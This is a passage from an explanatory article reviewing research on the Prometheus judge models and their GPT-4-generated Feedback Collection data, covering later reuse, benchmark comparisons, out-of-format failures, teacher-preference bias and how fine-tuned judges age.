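Here *x* is the input, *c* is the feedback the judge has written, and *p* is the probability the judge gives to each score. Training penalizes the squared difference between this average and the label, in addition to the usual penalty on the text.

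The researchers also found a weakness in training on GPT-4's feedback. When the trained judge scored training items, its root mean square error was only 0.12 points with GPT-4's feedback but 0.63 with its own. It had learned to work out scores from explanations that were better than those it could write. To fix this, they had the trained judge write new feedback for the whole dataset, kept the original scores, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the result.

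With Mistral-7B, the average correlation over four tests rose to 0.650, compared with 0.557 for ordinary training on the same data. Prometheus-2-7B reached 0.591 in a rerun, although it had also trained on the Preference Collection. Without the Feedback Bench, which is one of the four tests, the averages are 0.555, 0.452 and 0.506 respectively, so most of the gain carries over to other kinds of data.

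In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the Feedback Collection to train a judge with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own outputs that earn a higher reward. The judge writes several pieces of feedback for each record, and those that lead to a score near the label earn a higher reward. With Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model much larger than Prometheus, this raised the average Pearson correlation by 0.183 over the untrained model and by 0.084 over a judge trained on fixed examples. A simpler reward, given only for an exact match, made the correlation fall sharply.

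### A small part of larger mixtures

Researchers have also used the dataset to train reward models, which score or rank answers, often so that another model can learn from the results. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) used data from 45 sources to train reward models that take any written rubric as input. In their first selection of 20,000 examples, about 13% came from the Feedback Collection and 10% from the Preference Collection.

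They reused the rubrics but replaced GPT-4's feedback with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025. They discarded every example where R1's verdict differed from the label. Judging by the rounded shares they report, this removed about half of the Feedback Collection examples, compared with 31% of the whole selection. The discarded labels were not necessarily wrong, because R1 had to match a score from 1 to 5 exactly, without a reference answer in the prompt. The Preference Collection also lost about half of its examples, which is more surprising because random guessing between two responses would match the label half the time.

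More recent projects on rubrics and judges have used other data. *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), the same group's successor, covers 72 languages and draws on human preferences, exam questions, mathematics, code and safety data. *C2* (2026) starts from UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers, and adds helpful and deliberately misleading rubrics. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) mainly uses the written reasons that accompany preference data, and tests rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8 as an alternative.

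### Trained judges against newer general models

By 2025, small general models with no training as judges could beat the Prometheus judges at choosing between answers. The percentages of correct choices in the table come from the *mR3* paper.

| Judge | RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 72.1 | 60.9 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 88.0 | 80.1 |
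| R3, from Qwen3-4B | 87.5 | 79.4 |
| mR3, from Qwen3-4B | 89.7 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 89.7 | 84.3 |
| mR3, from Qwen3-14B | 90.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 90.3 | 85.0 |

Qwen3-4B has fewer than a third of M-Prometheus-14B's parameters but scored 8 points higher on RewardBench. Special training still helped the newer models, but only with the newer data, and by about 1 to 3 points in this table. The 14B version of mR3 did slightly better than GPT-OSS-120B, the much larger open model from OpenAI that wrote its training examples.

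Such gains depend heavily on how researchers run the untrained model. *R3* reports RewardBench scores of 81.8% for untrained Qwen3-4B and 87.5% for the trained version, an apparent gain of 5.7 points. *mR3* reports the same score for the trained version but 88.0% for the untrained model, so the gain disappears.

In the *R3* comparison, Prometheus 2 kept its lead on the Feedback Bench, where its rank correlation with the intended scores was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for untrained Qwen3-4B and 0.62 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Its correlation with human ratings of the coherence of news summaries was only 0.12, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5 mini. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that Prometheus 2 is specialized to data like its own rather than a robust judge across tasks.

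## What goes wrong when a judge is distilled from GPT-4?

Researchers outside the Prometheus team have criticized trained judges for failing on tasks unlike their training data, and the Feedback Collection for containing responses that no chatbot would write. They have also found that judges can favour the style of the model they were distilled from, and that judges get worse as the models they grade improve. The first two criticisms are based on tests of Prometheus or its data, but much of the evidence for the other two comes from other judges.

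### Poor results outside the training format

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four openly released judges on one another's test sets. Besides Prometheus, it used JudgeLM and PandaLM, which compare two responses, and Auto-J, which can compare or score. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on two pairwise tests and the Pearson correlation with the intended scores on the Feedback Bench.

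| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus-13B, comparing directly | 24.6 | 29.0 | – |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring each response | 54.2 | 45.3 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5-0613 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.743 |

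Prometheus-13B was the best judge on its own test and the worst on the other two. Much of the problem was the format, because the first Prometheus had only learned to score one response at a time. When the researchers had it score each response separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.58% to 54.24%.

That was still 30 points behind GPT-4. GPT-4 had also labelled the JudgeLM test, so its result there partly reflects agreement with its own labels, but the gap was just as large on the PandaLM test, which people labelled.

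The researchers also used LLMBar, a test made of pairs of responses in which only one follows the instruction. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong response looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. Guessing would be correct for about 50% of these pairs, but Prometheus-7B chose correctly in only 17% to 33%, and GPT-4 in 64% to 77%.

Prometheus learned to rely on reference answers, which LLMBar doesn't supply. That is the best defence of its results on the adversarial sets, but it can't be the whole explanation. Prometheus got 53% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, so the misleading polish in the adversarial pairs clearly made a difference. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which had learned to compare pairs, did little better on the adversarial sets, scoring 17% to 47%.

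The Feedback Collection was meant to teach judges to apply any criterion a user writes. Huang and colleagues had Prometheus-7B look for false statements in three kinds of text and toxic content in a fourth, using both its original prompt and a version adapted to the aspect being judged. The adapted prompt lowered accuracy slightly every time, by 1.0 to 2.4 points for false statements and by 4.1 points for toxicity. The researchers conclude that the judge had lost its general ability to follow instructions.

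That conclusion is too strong for the false-statement tests. Prometheus scored between 44% and 53% on them with either prompt, which is about chance, and a judge that can't spot false statements won't improve much by being told to look for them. Kim and colleagues also found that removing the rubric hurts performance on unfamiliar criteria, so the judge makes some use of it. The toxicity result is harder to dismiss, because Prometheus scored 81.2% with the original prompt and did worse when the prompt named what to look for.

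Prometheus 2 addressed part of the format problem by adding pairwise ranking. Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested its 7B version in *Praetor* while developing a rival judge. They showed it each pair in both orders and gave credit only if it chose correctly both times. Prometheus 2 scored 88.8% on a test made like its training data, 47.3% on Auto-J's English pairs and 35.2% on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a newer general model used without further training, scored 80.7%, 40.8% and 25.6%, so the ranking skill carried over to other data.

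Prometheus 2's scoring did not transfer as well to other benchmarks. Its correlation was 0.88 on the Feedback Bench but only 0.48 on FLASK, where untrained Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.66.

The format still limits its users. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade AI agents' use of software tools, had to run Prometheus 2 four times per item because it can't score four criteria at once. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) calls Prometheus 2 comparatively flexible because it accepts custom criteria, but concludes that most specialized judges are too limited for general use.

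### What a small classifier learned from the same data

Huang and colleagues argue that training on one task turns a language model into a classifier, a model that can only assign inputs to a fixed set of labels. To test this, they trained three models on the Feedback Collection:

- **Vicuna-7B, writing its answer.** This is an open chatbot model, trained in the usual way to produce text.
- **Vicuna-7B, score only.** The researchers replaced the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a score.
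- **DeBERTa.** This older kind of language model is about 20 times smaller than Vicuna-7B, and here it also output only a score.

The table gives each model's correlation with the intended scores and with GPT-4's scores.

| Model | Intended scores, seen rubrics | Intended scores, unseen rubrics | GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-13B, as released | 0.864 | 0.869 | – |
| Vicuna-7B, writing its answer | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.630 |
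| Vicuna-7B, score only | 0.846 | 0.831 | 0.627 |
| DeBERTa | 0.835 | 0.813 | 0.623 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.742 | 0.743 | – |

DeBERTa did almost as well as Prometheus without writing any feedback. The three new models' scores correlated more closely with one another (0.954 to 0.977) than with the labels, so the models made many of the same mistakes. This may be because some responses are mislabeled, and every model trained on the data departs from those labels in the same way.

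The last column suggests that the models learned little about how GPT-4 grades. If two judges have nothing in common except that both follow the intended scores, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of their correlations with those scores. For DeBERTa and GPT-4 on seen rubrics, that is

$$0.835 \times 0.742 \approx 0.62$$

which is almost exactly the correlation that Huang and colleagues measured. On this test, at least, the student learned to recover the scores GPT-4 was aiming for and picked up hardly any of GPT-4's other grading habits.

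DeBERTa and Prometheus were both tested on items made like their training data, where a simple shortcut may be enough, so the experiment doesn't show that DeBERTa could replace Prometheus elsewhere. Chiang and colleagues found that training on written feedback usually helps on outside tests.

### Sending doubtful cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues still see a use for trained judges in familiar cases, where they are accurate and cheap. Their method, CascadedEval, has the trained judge grade everything first and then sends the cases it is least sure about to GPT-4. They measure uncertainty by how widely the judge spreads its probabilities over possible tokens:

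$$SE = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the judge's output, *V* is the size of its vocabulary, and $p_{t,v}$ is the probability the judge gives to token *v* at step *t*. The value is close to 0 when the judge is nearly certain of every token. The researchers then subtract the same measure for the base model to isolate the confidence that came from training as a judge.

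Sending doubtful cases to GPT-4 has been tested with JudgeLM and Auto-J, but not with Prometheus. When half the cases went to GPT-4, JudgeLM's average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%. Sending a random half would have given about 74.3%, so choosing the doubtful cases added about 3 points and the rest of the gain came from using GPT-4. For half of the cases, the method also brings back the cost and changing versions that open judges were meant to avoid.

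Broader training data may be a better remedy. Leng and colleagues mixed 300,000 ordinary instruction examples into their judge's training data to preserve its ability to follow instructions. Without those examples, the judge's average correlation on scoring tests fell from 0.76 to 0.72.

### Made-to-order responses and a single teacher

GPT-4 wrote the flawed responses with the reference answer in its prompt. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* that these responses resemble the reference far more than a real model's mistakes would. A judge trained on them may learn to notice small departures from a good answer without seeing how weaker models actually fail. The photosynthesis item is a partial counterexample, though only one, because its response uses none of the chefs and straws in the reference answer.

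The MultiCritique paper also argues against using a single teacher, because a student that learns from GPT-4's feedback will learn its errors too. To build their own dataset, the researchers collected responses from eleven models and had four models criticize each response. GPT-4 then sorted the criticisms, dropped the bad ones and combined the rest.

Lan and colleagues compared four datasets by training the same base model, InternLM2-7B, on each. They measured how well each trained model's scores matched people's, how well it identified wrong answers (by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms), and whether its feedback helped other models revise their answers. GPT-4 rated the quality of the feedback and of some revisions from 1 to 10.

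| Training data | Correlation with human scores | Identifying wrong answers (F1, %) | Feedback quality | Revised maths and code that passed (%) | Revision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.388 | 24.7 | 3.73 | 14.5 | 3.32 |
| Auto-J | 0.454 | 67.8 | 3.56 | 14.6 | 3.47 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.530 | 58.7 | 4.42 | 15.8 | 3.54 |
| Feedback Collection | 0.330 | 49.8 | 2.54 | 18.8 | 4.57 |
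| MultiCritique | 0.582 | 75.2 | 5.71 | 19.3 | 5.78 |

The Feedback Collection was the worst of the four datasets for judging. It left the model's scores further from people's scores than they were before training. But it came second for revisions, well ahead of Auto-J and UltraFeedback.

The comparison put the Feedback Collection at a disadvantage, though. The two benchmarks had no rubrics or reference answers, so Lan and colleagues moved these parts of each record from the input to the output. The model then had to write its own rubric and reference answer before judging, which the original design was meant to make unnecessary. The change may also explain the good revisions, because the reviser could copy from the model's reference answer. When the researchers removed reference answers from MultiCritique's training data, the share of revised maths and code that passed fell from 19.3% to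 16.4%.

Lan and colleagues were also promoting a rival dataset, and their results for the Feedback Collection are not entirely consistent. Elsewhere in their paper, what appears to be the same model has a correlation of 0.381 and an F1 of 54.3%, which would still rank it last for judging.

MultiCritique's own results only weakly support the complaint about a single teacher. Training on criticisms from GPT-4 Turbo alone, with MultiCritique's questions and responses, gave a correlation with human scores of 0.585, compared with 0.597 for the combined criticisms from four critics. The much larger gap between the Feedback Collection and MultiCritique must come mainly from other differences, such as the realistic responses, the more detailed criteria, the newer version of GPT-4 or the changed format.

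### What an open judge inherits from GPT-4

Users of an open judge such as Prometheus avoid GPT-4's version changes and per-answer fees, but they still need hardware to run the judge.

Distilling a judge from GPT-4 only partly solves the problem of relying on a closed model. Anyone can inspect the judge and its training data, but GPT-4, which belongs to a private company, wrote the examples that define a good answer.

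The standard may therefore favour GPT-4's own writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for this using the Preference Collection, the pairwise dataset built from the Feedback Collection. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on 2,000 sampled records and another on the same inputs, but with verdicts and feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead.

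One bias test pairs a deliberately worse response written by GPT-4 with a better one written by another model. The judge distilled from GPT-4 picked the better response 25.3% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the judge distilled from GPT-3.5. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, however, the judge distilled from GPT-4 agreed with people 73.4% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the other judge.

Mistral-7B scored only 32.2% on the bias test before it was trained on GPT-4's data, so most of its difficulty with the test predates that training. The training lowered its score by about 7 points.

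Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to GPT-4 favoring its own responses when it labels data. In the Preference Collection, however, GPT-4 wrote both responses in every pair and the verdicts came from the intended scores, so the labels can't cause the bias that way. The written feedback is a more likely source. When the researchers kept only records on which both teachers gave the same verdict, the gap between the two judges did not shrink (24.7% to 32.0%). They also found that GPT-4's feedback tends to praise depth and rich detail, which are typical of its own answers.

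This is the most direct evidence of such a bias in this family of data, but Liu and colleagues did not test the released Prometheus models. To reduce the bias, they used a second model to filter out doubtful labels and rewrite the feedback in Auto-J's data. This raised accuracy on the bias test from 18.2% to 39.1%.

A judge may also favour other models that learned from its relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained student models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3, and then had the same three models judge the students. For two teachers *i* and *j*, they calculated

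$$PLS = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar{w}_i}{\bar{w}_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar{w}_j}{\bar{w}_j}\right)$$

where $w_{ii}$ is the win rate that teacher *i* gives its own student and $\bar{w}_i$ is that student's average win rate from both teachers. If each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the result is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect can be large but depends on the models. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that judges were partly rewarding a familiar style.

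Li and colleagues found leakage of about 19% to 22% when the model that generated the training data had learned from the judge. Prometheus is the reverse case, a judge that learned from the data generator. It could plausibly favour the many chatbots trained on GPT-4's answers, but Li and colleagues did not test Prometheus or the Feedback Collection.

Newer judges still commonly favour responses written by related models. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in nine of the twelve related pairs of judge and response-writing model it examined, though it did not include Prometheus.

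### How judges age

An open judge is repeatable because its version is fixed, but this also means it doesn't keep up with the models it grades. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this with their own judges, not Prometheus. They used competition mathematics problems, which have checkable answers, and split the answering models into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17% to 26% of the problems and a stronger group that solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

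The researchers trained each of three base models as a judge in three ways, using the weaker models' answers. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Those answers were not simply harder to judge, because judges trained on the stronger models' answers were usually more accurate on those than on the weaker models' answers.

Retraining on the stronger answers improved the judges by up to 7.6 points. The gain was largest with a method that learns from both good and bad judgments, and minimal with ordinary fine-tuning, the method used for Prometheus. The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training, even when the answers came from the same models.

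These numbers come from mathematics problems with one right answer, so they may not apply to Prometheus, which grades writing such as travel blog posts against a rubric. But its training data has the same weakness, since every response in it came from GPT-4 in 2023. Users can raise the standard for a score of 5 by supplying a better reference answer from a newer model, but this doesn't train the judge to recognize the mistakes that newer models make.
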